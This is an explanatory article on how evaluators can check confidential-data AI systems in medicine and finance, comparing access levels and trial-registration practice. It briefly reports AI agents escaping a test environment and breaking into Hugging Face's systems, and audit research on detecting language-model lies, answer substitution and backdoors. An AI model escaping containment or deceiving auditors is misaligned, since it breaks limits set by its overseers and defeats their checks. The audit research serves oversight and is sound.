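# How independent evaluators can check AI systems built on confidential data in medicine, transport, finance and other sectors

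## What sector AI developers keep confidential, and who wants to check it

A sector AI system is an artificial intelligence (AI) system built for a particular use, such as reading X-rays, pricing insurance, scoring loan applications, sorting job candidates or driving a car. The developer is the company that builds the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital or a bank. An evaluator is anyone outside the developer who tests a claim about the system's safety. The evaluator may be a regulator, a hired auditor, an academic group or the deployer's own team.

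Much of what an evaluator would like to examine is proprietary data, meaning data that the developer controls and keeps confidential. Developers have real reasons for this secrecy, but the reasons differ from file to file, and an arrangement that protects a patient's privacy may do nothing to protect a trade secret.

### The data behind a system

A hypothetical AI system finds lung nodules, small spots that are sometimes cancers, on chest X-rays. Its developer licensed one million images from 40 hospitals and promises in its brochure that the system catches 90% of nodules.

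The million images are the training data, the examples from which the model learns. They come with labels, the correct answers, which here are marks that radiologists drew around each nodule. Labels deserve as much attention as images because if the radiologists overlooked faint nodules, the model learns to overlook them too, and a test that relies on the same radiologists' marks will count those misses as correct.

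Developers measure a model's performance on test data, which are kept separate from the training data because a model can partly memorise what it learned from. If both sets contain the same X-ray, or even different X-rays of the same patient, the score overstates the model's performance. Nobody can rule out this overlap by looking at the test data alone.

Training produces the model's weights, the numbers (often many millions) that turn an image into an answer. Anyone who copies the weights and the software around them has more or less copied the product. The developer also holds internal test reports, which may cover earlier versions, particular age groups or each of the 40 hospitals, and may include results that are not in the brochure.

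After an AI system is sold, records build up of what it flagged, what staff did about it and what happened to the patient. These records can hold facts that no training file contains. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, runs a pilot in six states in which private vendors' AI systems help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denials. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for records of the pilot. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests and that the share rose to 84% after human clinical review, which means reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not.

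### What "catches 90% of nodules" means

The brochure's figure is the system's sensitivity, the share of real cases that it flags. A high sensitivity is easy to achieve on its own, since a system that flags every X-ray has a sensitivity of 100%. So an evaluator also asks for the specificity, the share of healthy cases that the system does not flag.

A radiologist who must act on the alarms will care more about the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct. This depends on how common nodules are among the patients, which the developer does not control. Suppose the invented system also has a specificity of 90%, and two deployers each run it on 1,000 patients.

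| Measure | Question | Screening clinic (20 of 1,000 patients have a nodule) | Chest hospital (200 of 1,000 have one) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Of patients with a nodule, how many does the system flag? | 18 of 20 (90%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Specificity | Of patients without one, how many does it leave alone? | 882 of 980 (90%) | 720 of 800 (90%) |
| Positive predictive value | Of its alarms, how many are correct? | 18 of 116 (16%) | 180 of 260 (69%) |

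The same product, with the same accurate brochure, raises five false alarms for every true one at the clinic, while most of its alarms at the chest hospital are correct.

Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the threshold the developer sets. The model gives each image a score, and a score above the threshold raises an alarm. With a lower threshold, the model catches more nodules but raises more false alarms. Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare models without fixing a threshold. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with a nodule a higher score than a randomly chosen X-ray without one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC measures how well a model ranks cases, but a hospital cannot tell from it how many false alarms to expect.

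Real products show why one number is not enough. The *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* covers 20 products that Japan's regulator approved. One was tested on 704 cases, 327 of which had a positive COVID-19 test. Its sensitivity was 89.6%, very close to the invented brochure's figure, but its specificity was 37.1%, so it wrongly flagged about 63 of every 100 people without the infection. None of the 20 products came with complete information on the sex, age and ethnicity or nationality of the people in its standalone test, and 16 came with only the number of cases.

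American summaries are similar. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the 168 AI devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in 2024. Fewer than a fifth of the public summaries gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, and 15.5% reported race or ethnicity. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* cautions that a public summary does not always contain everything the agency received, so the developers may well have told the FDA more. A hospital deciding whether to buy a device has only the summary unless the developer volunteers the rest.

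### Four reasons for secrecy

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, attribute companies' resistance to auditors to two concerns, trade secrets and privacy. In sector AI, third-party licences are another reason. Security is a further one, though companies often describe it as one of the other three.

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. The X-ray developer could plausibly claim its weights, labelling instructions and selection of images as trade secrets. Because the feared harm comes from rivals, the evaluator signs a confidentiality agreement, has no stake in a competitor and may use the data only for the evaluation. Money can compensate the developer for any remaining risk. Even narrow access carries risk. According to Goyal and colleagues, outsiders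 who can only send a model questions and read its answers have worked out some of its characteristics, extracted training data and trained imitations of it.

Privacy protects the patients in the images, and the developer cannot waive it for them. Compensating the developer would not help the patients either. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), part of a policy report by a US Commerce Department agency, notes that an evaluator testing a lending system for discrimination may need personal data about loan applicants. It helps to collect less data, obscure the sensitive parts, or have the evaluator work in a secure analysis environment, a controlled computer system that runs analyses but does not let raw data out.

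Licences can prevent a developer from sharing data with evaluators even when it is willing to. The 40 hospitals may have allowed the company to train a model on their images but forbidden it to pass the images on. Anonymising the images would not lift this restriction, because it is contractual. The developer needs new permission from all 40 hospitals unless the original licences allow inspection by evaluators. Including that clause at the start is far easier than seeking 40 permissions later.

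Developers keep some information confidential for security, because a hostile person could misuse it. A fraudster who learns which patterns trigger a bank's fraud detector will avoid them, and someone with the X-ray system's weights could search for small changes to an image that would hide a nodule. NTIA recommends vetting researchers, monitoring and limiting their access, and controlling when and how sensitive information is shared. A promise not to compete with the developer does much to protect a trade secret, but it does not prevent this kind of misuse.

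The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), writing about general-purpose models, accepts that developers have legitimate grounds for withholding details of their training data, but notes that silence can also conceal bad practice, such as the use of unlicensed material. That second motive deserves no accommodation, but outsiders may be unable to detect it. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of what vendors tell public-sector buyers, quotes a company selling object detection for cities, which said its training data were proprietary, came from in-house and commercial sources, and met standards "exceeding industry best-practice". The study gave this answer the lowest of three scores. A buyer cannot tell from it whether the company is protecting a trade secret, complying with a licence or hiding something embarrassing.

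Evaluators can sensibly start by asking the developer why it keeps each kind of file confidential. The reasons should differ, since privacy and licences are major concerns for the images, while trade secrecy and security are major concerns for the weights. Withholding internal test reports is the hardest to defend. A table of sensitivity by hospital contains no patient records and doesn't show how to build the product, though a competitor's sales staff may learn from it where the product is weak.

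### Who wants to check, and what each can demand

Regulators have the strongest powers on paper. The European Commission's *Article 74*, the official text of the market-surveillance rules in the European Union's AI Act, entitles national authorities to "full access" to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems, where relevant and necessary for their tasks. (Developers use validation data to tune a model before the final test.) An authority can get source code only if it gives reasons, needs the code to judge whether the system conforms to the Act, and has already exhausted the tests it can run with the data and documents or found them insufficient. It must keep everything it obtains confidential. For systems that banks and other regulated financial firms use in their services, the authority is normally the financial supervisor.

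Most of the duties that these authorities will enforce do not apply yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices, vehicles and other products with their own safety laws. The X-ray system would fall under the later date.

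Deployers have a different kind of power, since they can decline to buy. For a short time, American hospitals also had the support of a federal rule. The *HTI-1 Final Rule* from ONC, the federal office that certifies health-record software, required transparency about the predictive algorithms in certified products, which support care at more than 96% of the country's hospitals. From January 2025, users of a predictive tool in such software, for example a sepsis alert, could see 31 "source attributes", including who paid for the tool, what data it learned from, how its developer validated it and its known risks. In October 2026, ONC finalised a rule that removes this requirement from 28 December 2026. The original proposal, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have dropped 34 of the 60 certification criteria. The final version drops only 14, but it still removes the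 AI disclosure requirement, as Pennic (2026) also reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

The office argued that clinicians rarely opened these "model cards" and that compliance discouraged investment. The first point is probably true but only partly relevant. As Nonalgorithmic recounts, some of the many commenters who opposed the change replied that the real readers were hospitals' purchasing, governance and safety teams. Those teams can still ask for all 31 items, but only by writing them into the contract, and a small hospital negotiating with a large vendor may not get them.

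Hospitals also do not always know that they are responsible for the checking. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (Goerss, Byskov and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 55 people in and around hospitals in Denmark, Sweden, Germany and Poland. Prospective users wanted to know what data had gone into a tool, how its developer had validated it and where it fails. Yet most physicians did not regard verification as their job. One radiologist said, "I assume that every icon that lands on my desktop has been checked". The interviews took place in 2023 and 2024 with people recruited through the researchers' own contacts, so they do not show how widespread this attitude is. Goerss and colleagues nonetheless call this a dangerous gap in responsibility, because they think current certification is poorly suited to AI and leaves quality control to users.

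Similarly, a bank can cite federal guidance when negotiating to see a vendor's test data, but the vendor can still refuse. The Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies jointly issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2011. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and discusses models bought from vendors. But Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the agencies as saying that the document sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism".

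Hired auditors see only what their contract allows. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the best recent account, found that developers decide how much access to give and that evaluators "rarely — if ever" receive training data. Many can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, the lowest of several levels of access. The paper covers the makers of the most advanced general-purpose models, so its findings may not apply exactly to a company selling X-ray software.

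Academic researchers, journalists and trade unions generally have no right to see what developers keep confidential. They can test a publicly available system without asking permission, though NTIA warns that they risk legal claims for copyright infringement or breach of the terms of service. The X-ray system is not open to the public, so a university group would have to find a hospital that uses it and will let them in, or persuade the developer to give them access. NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024) reports that people who commented on the agency's inquiry named lack of access as one of the chief barriers to holding AI developers to account.

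### How far the comparison with medicines goes

Medicine has dealt with a similar conflict for decades. A drug's sponsor, the company or institution that runs and pays for its trials, holds the results. A regulator examines them in confidence and decides whether the drug may be sold. Outside researchers want to check both the results and the decision, and they ask for patient-level data, the records of each trial participant, when summary tables would leave out too much. Sponsors have objected on grounds of commercial confidentiality and patients' privacy. These disputes led to public registers of trials, rules on sharing data, and the practice of redaction, which means removing confidential passages from a document before publishing it. An AI developer is in a similar position to the sponsor, and the regulator for medical AI is often the same agency that regulates drugs.

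The parallel is weakest for training data. Trial data are evidence about a drug, so a rival who obtains them learns whether the drug works but still has to manufacture it. (The rival might use the data to get a copy approved, so many countries grant data exclusivity, a fixed period in which competitors may not rely on a company's data for their own approvals.) Training data are evidence about an AI system but are also used to build it, so a rival with the million labelled X-rays could train a competing system on them directly. An evaluator who asks for training data is therefore asking for more than drug researchers did, and medicine's precedents apply most naturally to test data, test reports and records of use.

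Place also matters more for an X-ray system than for a tablet. Patients differ between hospitals in both cases, but the tablet stays the same, while the X-ray system takes in images that each hospital produces with its own machines and habits. The Japanese review includes a lung-nodule product with an overall sensitivity of 67.7%. Across four scanner makers, its sensitivity stayed between 65% and 69%, but its false alarms ranged from 1.3 to 2.9 per patient. The usual response is external validation, which means measuring performance on people or places that played no part in building the model, but one round of it may not be enough for a hospital with unusual equipment.

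AI devices also reach the market with much less evidence from patients than new drugs do. Most go through an FDA route that requires a device to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, a 2026 analysis, found registered trials for only 34 of the devices, and most of those trials took place in single academic centres or well-funded health systems. Many AI products therefore have no hidden trial for an outside researcher to demand, and the evaluator may have to produce the evidence.

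Finally, an AI model, unlike a drug's molecule, may change after approval. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a developer can describe planned changes to an AI device in advance, and how it will assess them, so that it need not submit a new application for each one. Only 16.7% of the devices authorised in 2024 reported such a plan. With or without one, an evaluator has to record exactly which version they tested. If the X-ray developer retrains its model in June, a good result from March is for a version the hospital no longer uses.

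## Choosing the access that a safety claim needs

An evaluator does better to start with the safety claim and ask for the least access that could show it to be false. Developers may refuse a request for all their data, and an evaluator who accepts whatever they offer may end up testing something other than the claim. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), an audit of robustness (a system's ability to keep working when its inputs are noisy or unusual) also starts with a specified claim, and the auditor then weighs the evidence that the available access allows.

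The claim that the X-ray system "catches 90% of nodules" is too vague to test because it leaves out the patients, the threshold and the version. A testable claim would be that version 3.2, at the developer's threshold, flags at least 90% of nodules in adults at hospitals that supplied no training images. A batch of X-rays from such a hospital would refute this claim if the system flagged clearly fewer than 90% of the nodules in them. To run this test, the evaluator needs the software and a willing hospital, but none of the developer's million images. If the developer claimed instead that no patient appears in both its training data and its test data, the evaluator would have to compare the two sets, because new X-rays can't show whether they overlap.

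### Black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes the kinds of access an evaluator can have, in terms that later papers still use. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. With white-box access, the evaluator can also inspect the model's weights and activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and train it further. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the model's raw scores. Outside-the-box access means seeing the material around the model, including training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

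Outside-the-box access is separate from the other kinds of access. Having the complete weights of the X-ray system does not give an evaluator a list of the hospitals whose images the system was trained on. An evaluator who has all million images but not the software cannot find out what the system would output for a new patient.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing misses too much. A system accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so tests miss rare failures. A developer who knows the test cases can also adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. The first objection is weaker for a product with a single use, such as the X-ray system. A hospital needs to know how the system performs on its own patients, and a random sample of them can show that. But a sample is a poor way to find rare failures. Even if the system makes no errors on 300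 X-rays, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. The second objection applies fully to the X-ray system, and the remedy is to keep the test images secret.

Deeper access brings a greater risk of leaks, but developers can grant it in several ways without transferring files. Casper and colleagues describe one in which an evaluator analyses the model's internals through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

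### What six common claims require

The table applies these distinctions to six claims a developer might make about the X-ray system. "Test data" means whichever cases the test uses, which need not come from the developer.

| Claim | Outputs | Test data | Training data | Internals | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a new site | Yes | Yes, from the new site | No, only a list of source hospitals | No | The claim is about answers for patients whom the developer has never seen |
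| Equal accuracy across groups | Yes | Yes, with each patient's group and diagnosis | No | No | Error rates can be compared only where the correct answer is known |
| No overlap between training and test data | No | Yes, the developer's | Yes, at least patient identifiers | No | Overlap shows only when someone compares the two sets |
| Correct labels | No | Yes, images and labels | A sample, if the claim covers training labels | No | Qualified people have to look at the images again |
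| Lawful origin of the data | No | Sources and licences | Sources and licences, with a sample to trace | No | Permission depends on contracts and consent, which an image does not show |
| Stability after updates | Yes, from both versions | Yes, the same cases each time | No, unless the update may have learned from the test cases | No, only proof of which version is running | The claim compares two sets of answers |

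None of the six strictly requires access to the system's internals. Such access becomes useful when an evaluator suspects that the developer is faking answers, wants to know why a system fails, or is looking for a failure that ordinary cases would not trigger.

**Accuracy at a new site.** For this test, the developer has to provide little more than the use of its product and a list of the 40 hospitals, so that the evaluator can confirm the site is new. The hospital does most of the work. To measure a sensitivity near 90% to within about five percentage points, with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs roughly 140 patients with nodules. That means testing about 700 patients at the chest hospital, where one in five has a nodule, or about 7,000 at the screening clinic, where one in 50 does.

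**Equal accuracy across groups.** Comparing groups takes still more patients, because the estimate for each group is uncertain. Measuring the difference in sensitivity between men and women to within five points takes about 280 men and 280 women with nodules, and finding that many takes about 14,000 men and 14,000 women at the clinic. Access to the training data would not reduce these numbers. It could help explain a gap, for example by showing that few of the training images came from women, so the evaluator can request it after finding a gap.

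To check that no patient appears in both the training and test sets, the evaluator needs only a list of patient identifiers from each set, not the images, provided that each patient has the same identifier in both. Comparing the image files would catch exact copies but miss two different X-rays of one patient. The comparison can run on the developer's computers, but the evaluator then needs some proof that the lists are genuine.

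The evaluator can also avoid the problem by testing the system on X-rays taken after the developer finished training it, at a hospital outside the original 40. Those X-rays cannot be in the training data, so nobody has to open the files. This replaces the developer's score with a new one but doesn't show whether the old score was trustworthy. That may not matter to a hospital deciding whether to buy the system, but it probably should matter to a regulator who has relied on the old score.

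To check the labels in a test set of X-rays, a second panel of radiologists has to reread the X-rays marked clear as well as those marked with a nodule. Suppose the developer's radiologists marked 100 nodules in 1,000 X-rays, and the system flagged 90 of them, a sensitivity of 90%. If the panel then finds 20 faint nodules in X-rays marked clear, and the system missed all 20, its sensitivity falls to 75% (90 of 120). The panel can begin with a random sample, which exposes fewer patients' images and takes less of the radiologists' time.

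**Lawful origin.** An evaluator can read the 40 licences, check that they permit training a commercial product, and trace a random sample of images back to the hospitals' records. These checks require much less access than a full copy of the data set. Casper and colleagues note that auditors may need the training data themselves to judge whether a developer used copyrighted material lawfully. That problem is more pressing for models trained on text and pictures from the internet than for a system trained on licensed X-rays. Reading the licences cannot rule out that the developer left a source off the list.

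To check whether a system's performance is stable after an update, the evaluator needs both versions' answers case by case, because total scores can hide a change. If the old and new versions each find 180 of 200 nodules, both have a sensitivity of 90%, yet the new version may miss 15 nodules that the old one found and find 15 that the old one missed. The evaluator also has to keep the cases secret, so that the developer cannot tune the update to them, and has to know which version is answering. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that makers of general-purpose models sometimes update a model in the middle of an evaluation, or swap in a weaker version when their servers are busy, without telling the evaluator. The paper recommends that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change.

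One evaluator does not need to test all six claims. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that nobody sees the whole of a complex AI system, since the developer's staff have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that controlled tests miss. For the X-ray system, a hospital is well placed to test accuracy on its own patients. A regulator or a hired auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement is better placed to compare patient lists and read licences.

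### A finer scheme from 2026

A request for "white-box access" leaves much unsettled, including which documents the evaluator will receive and how long they will have. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides access into access to the model, information about it, and time. The paper is about testing whether the most advanced general-purpose models could, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack, but the division is useful for any system.

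They then combine the parts into three levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about training data | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions with fewer safeguards | Topics and sources left out, sensitive topics included, subjects covered in later training | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box, including raw probabilities and further training | Same as AL1 | At least 20 business days |
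| AL3 | White-box | Detailed breakdown of the contents, and how the developer collected and filtered them | More than 20 business days |

The figure of 20 business days comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats it as suitable for most evaluations. In practice, evaluators have had much less time. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, had about a week or less.

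For sector AI, the individual parts are more useful than the combined levels. To check for overlap, an evaluator of the X-ray system needs detailed information about the training data and perhaps a few days, but no access to the model. Under the combined levels, that evaluator would have to ask for AL3, which also gives access to the model's activations. Those are of no use for the task and could help someone reconstruct the model. Even AL3 provides only descriptions of the training data. The closest option to comparing patient lists appears elsewhere in the paper as "controlled querying of datasets", which lets an evaluator query the data without receiving it. Charnock and colleagues say that companies need not offer the same level on every part.

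*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four assurance levels for how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest, they can rule out any deception large enough to matter. The paper describes the top two levels as not yet feasible.

Both papers, which date from January 2026, found training data almost entirely closed to outsiders. Charnock and colleagues found no maker of the most advanced models that appeared to have disclosed training data beyond AL1. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that evaluators rarely if ever see training data, model internals or even basic documentation about training, although developers acknowledge that they rely on such information for their own confidence in their safeguards. Charnock and colleagues used only public information, so they may have missed confidential arrangements that gave more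 access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* also draws on its authors' direct experience.

A case from later in the year suggests that outside access stayed narrow even after a serious incident. Goyal and colleagues describe how OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

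### Whether more queries can replace deeper access

If a developer refuses to show the internals, an evaluator might ask for something else instead, such as permission to run many more tests. Goyal and colleagues measured how well such trades work. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that learns to answer an audit question from models for which the researchers already know the answer. They then varied three resources:

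- **Access** began with the model's final answer, then added its raw score or word probabilities, and then its hidden layers (the successive stages of calculation inside the model), starting from the one nearest the output.
- **Data** meant the number of queries, or of recorded exchanges with the model. It did not mean training data.
- **Computing power** meant the size of the probe, counted in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it.

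The experiment was run 64 times for every combination, on three tasks. For one task, the table gives the "error", which is the average distance between the estimated and true fairness gap, so lower is better. For the other two, it gives the AUROC, which measures how well the probe separates dishonest answers from honest ones.

| | Fairness gap | Substituted answers | Lies by language models |
|---|---|---|---|
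| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 large language models |
| Queries or exchanges | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | From 100 up to 3,000 for each model |
| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Effect of more access | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | First hidden layer adds 0.13 to AUROC; each later one adds 0.01 or less |
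| Effect of more queries | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Helps up to about 100 queries | Adds 0.17 to AUROC without hidden layers, 0.06 with them |
| Effect of a larger probe | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Rarely helps | Adds at most 0.035 to AUROC |

**Fairness gaps.** The fairness gap in this study is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a lender's model approves 30% of men and 20% of women, the gap is 0.10. Queries and computing power could largely replace access to internals because the gap is defined by the model's outputs. With 100 queries and a large probe, auditors could estimate the gap quite accurately from the final answers alone.

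This gap does not measure equal accuracy, the property in the earlier table. If nodules are more common in older patients, a perfectly accurate X-ray system will flag older patients more often and show a large gap. To test for equal accuracy, an evaluator also needs correct diagnoses, which are usually much harder to obtain than queries.

In the second task, a dishonest developer substitutes the model's answer to a different input, chosen so that the prediction flips while the model's apparent confidence stays similar. A probe that saw only the final answer did no better than chance, however many queries or parameters it had. Access to the raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC on average, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the first layer helps because it is closest to the input and keeps traces of it that later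 layers lose.

How much access the auditor needed also depended on how skilled the deception was. In an easier version, the developer picked the most similar input with the opposite prediction. Those substitutes tended to be borderline cases with scores near zero, and the auditor could detect them almost perfectly from the raw score alone.

For the X-ray system, this matters most if the evaluator has to send images to the developer's server and trust the results. Running the software on the hospital's own computers leaves much less opportunity for substitution, and may be easier to negotiate than access to hidden layers.

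The third task used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probe had to distinguish the models' honest replies from lies they had been instructed to tell about simple facts. Extra exchanges partly made up for a lack of access to hidden layers. With 3,000 exchanges and no hidden layers, the probe's average AUROC was 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 it reached with 100 exchanges and one hidden layer. With 3,000 exchanges and one hidden layer, it reached 0.98. This effect varied by model, and on Mistral extra exchanges could fully replace the hidden layer.

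These scores dropped sharply when the probes were tested on new kinds of lies. Probes with full access and the most training exchanges averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they had learned from but only 0.67 on other kinds, such as a model denying knowledge it has. Among probes with access to hidden layers, those trained on more exchanges did slightly worse on the new kinds on average, probably because they had adapted too closely to the old one. An evaluator buying a lie detector for an AI system that drafts radiology reports, for example, should ask which kinds of lies the detector has been tested on.

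Charnock and colleagues are more pessimistic, saying that the different parts of access do not appear to be substitutable. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, which would be very hard to find through queries even with the full training data. They accept, though, that deeper access can partly offset a short evaluation. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Charnock and colleagues are reasoning about hidden dangers, while the clearest substitution that Goyal and colleagues measured was for a property of ordinary outputs. For hidden dangers, the substituted-answers experiment also found that queries alone were useless.

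### What the experiments can say about commercial systems

The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, each taking five numbers as input and learning from artificial data. A chest X-ray can have millions of pixels, and a commercial system may fail only for an unusual scanner or a small group of patients. The advantage of artificial models is that the researchers know the true fairness gap and exactly which answers are false. The experiments are therefore good evidence about which resource matters for which kind of question. They are poor evidence about how much of each resource an audit needs, so they don't show that 100 queries are enough to audit an X-ray system or a credit score.

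The simulated auditor also had help that a real one would lack. For the fairness task, the probe was trained on 1,155 models with known gaps before being tested on a new one, while a hospital's evaluator typically has only one product to work with. Some of the paper's charts show the best of the 64 runs at each setting instead of the average, and an evaluator in the field could not tell which run was best. However, Goyal and colleagues note that other audit methods might do better with the same resources, so their scores are a minimum for what auditors can achieve. For a fairness gap, an evaluator can skip the probe and compare the two groups' averages over a few thousand queries.

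The study's largest gap for sector AI is that it varied access to model internals but not to training data, which Goyal and colleagues leave to future work. It therefore doesn't show how many extra queries, if any number, could make up for missing data access when checking claims about overlap, labels and lawful origin. Extra queries might at most raise a suspicion of overlap, if the X-ray system did much better on the developer's test images than on fresh ones. Different scanners or sicker patients could produce the same difference, and the evaluator could find out which explanation was right only by comparing the lists of training and test patients.

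## Registering an evaluation before it begins

An evaluator should register the plan after deciding what to test and before seeing any results. Otherwise, people can leave an evaluation unreported if it goes badly, or change it to get a better result if it falls slightly short.

Suppose the X-ray system really catches 85% of nodules, and its developer tests it at ten hospitals with 140 nodule patients each. Any one test has about a 6% chance of showing 90% or more by luck, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 45%. If the developer publishes only that one, it misleads readers even though every number it reports is accurate. An evaluator could also make the results of a single test misleading by lowering the alarm threshold after seeing the scores, or by leaving out a group of patients on whom the system did badly.

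### How medicine came to register trials

Drug research had both problems on a large scale. *Barriers to and facilitators of interventions to counter publication bias* (Kien, Nußbaumer and colleagues, 2014) cites reviews in which 7% to 79% of studies were never published, depending on the group of studies. In 31% to 62% of studies, at least one primary outcome (a main measurement the trial set out to make) changed between registration and publication. The paper also cites a check of 585 registered trials that had ended before 2009, which found no results anywhere for 23% of them, although an estimated 254,000 people had taken part in those unreported trials.

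Registration means entering a trial's plan in a public database before the trial starts. Outsiders can then see that the trial exists and what it was supposed to measure, though registration doesn't force anyone to publish the results.

The fastest change came from medical journals, which could not fine anyone. From September 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors would consider a trial for publication only if its researchers had registered it. According to Kien and colleagues, the number of registered trials rose by 73% between May and October 2005, from 13,153 to 22,714.

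A 2007 US law requires sponsors to register many drug and device trials and to post summary results on the government's register, ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of completion. The detailed rule on who must report what took effect only in January 2017.

The first Europe-wide register of drug trials, required by a 2001 directive, opened in 2004, but the public could not search it until 2011 (DeVito, 2022, *Trends and variation in data*). Even then it showed no results. Under the current Clinical Trials Regulation, which has applied since 2022, sponsors must post a summary of results and a version for lay readers on a newer register called CTIS, generally within a year. Britain introduced a similar 12-month duty on 28 April 2026, according to its Health Research Authority (HRA).

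### How many sponsors comply, and what happens to the rest

The registers made it possible to count the missing results, which researchers and regulators have done repeatedly.

| Trials | Results within a year | Results at any time before the count |
|---|---|---|
| US, ended between 2008 and August 2012 | 13% | 38% |
| US, covered by the 2017 rule, counted in a 2020 study | 41% | 64% |
| US, FDA's own analysis, 2026 | No figure | 70% |
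| EU, first 234 trials due on CTIS, 2026 | 50% | 58% |

The first row comes from *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* and the second from a study cited in Fagan's 2026 law article, *The Governance of Clinical Trial Data*. The American counts used different methods, so the steady improvement they suggest may not be real. The FDA says 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law have no results on the register. The law firm King & Spalding points out that the agency did not disclose which years it examined or how many of the trials were of devices.

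The European figures come from Bruckner, in *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*. Bruckner, who founded the transparency group TranspariMED, led a study that found 98 of the 234 trials without substantive results. Some of their sponsors had uploaded files anyway, but nobody had checked the contents. The team found 47 supposed results documents that lacked data for at least one primary outcome, the number of participants, or both.

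The European Medicines Agency (EMA) answered health groups' complaints in its *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network to letter* (2026), promising better reminders, closer monitoring and published counts by the end of the year. Bruckner (2026) acknowledges in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* that the agency had begun to act by November. There is some reason for optimism, since reporting on the older European register rose from 50% in 2018 to 84% in a later count cited in *Reporting of interventional clinical trial results in an academic center*.

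Penalties have played almost no part in American enforcement of trial reporting rules. The FDA can currently fine a sponsor up to $15,107 a day, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. In March 2026 it sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials. Yet *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) counts only 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. In July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page showed no fines in any of those eight cases. The agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). When campaigners petitioned for fines, the FDA agreed to publish its preliminary warnings but refused to commit to penalties, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

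Whether fines would help depends on why sponsors fail to report. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, says companies are suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, who write for a blog on FDA law, think most failures come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible. Fagan accepts both explanations. A company that could gain or lose billions of dollars on a late-stage trial may have a motive to hide a bad result, and a large fine could deter it. A university group whose grant has run out may have nobody left to do the work, which takes an estimated 40 hours. Fagan proposes paying such groups $3,000 to $5,000 per completed report, funded by heavy users of trial data such as insurers and AI developers.

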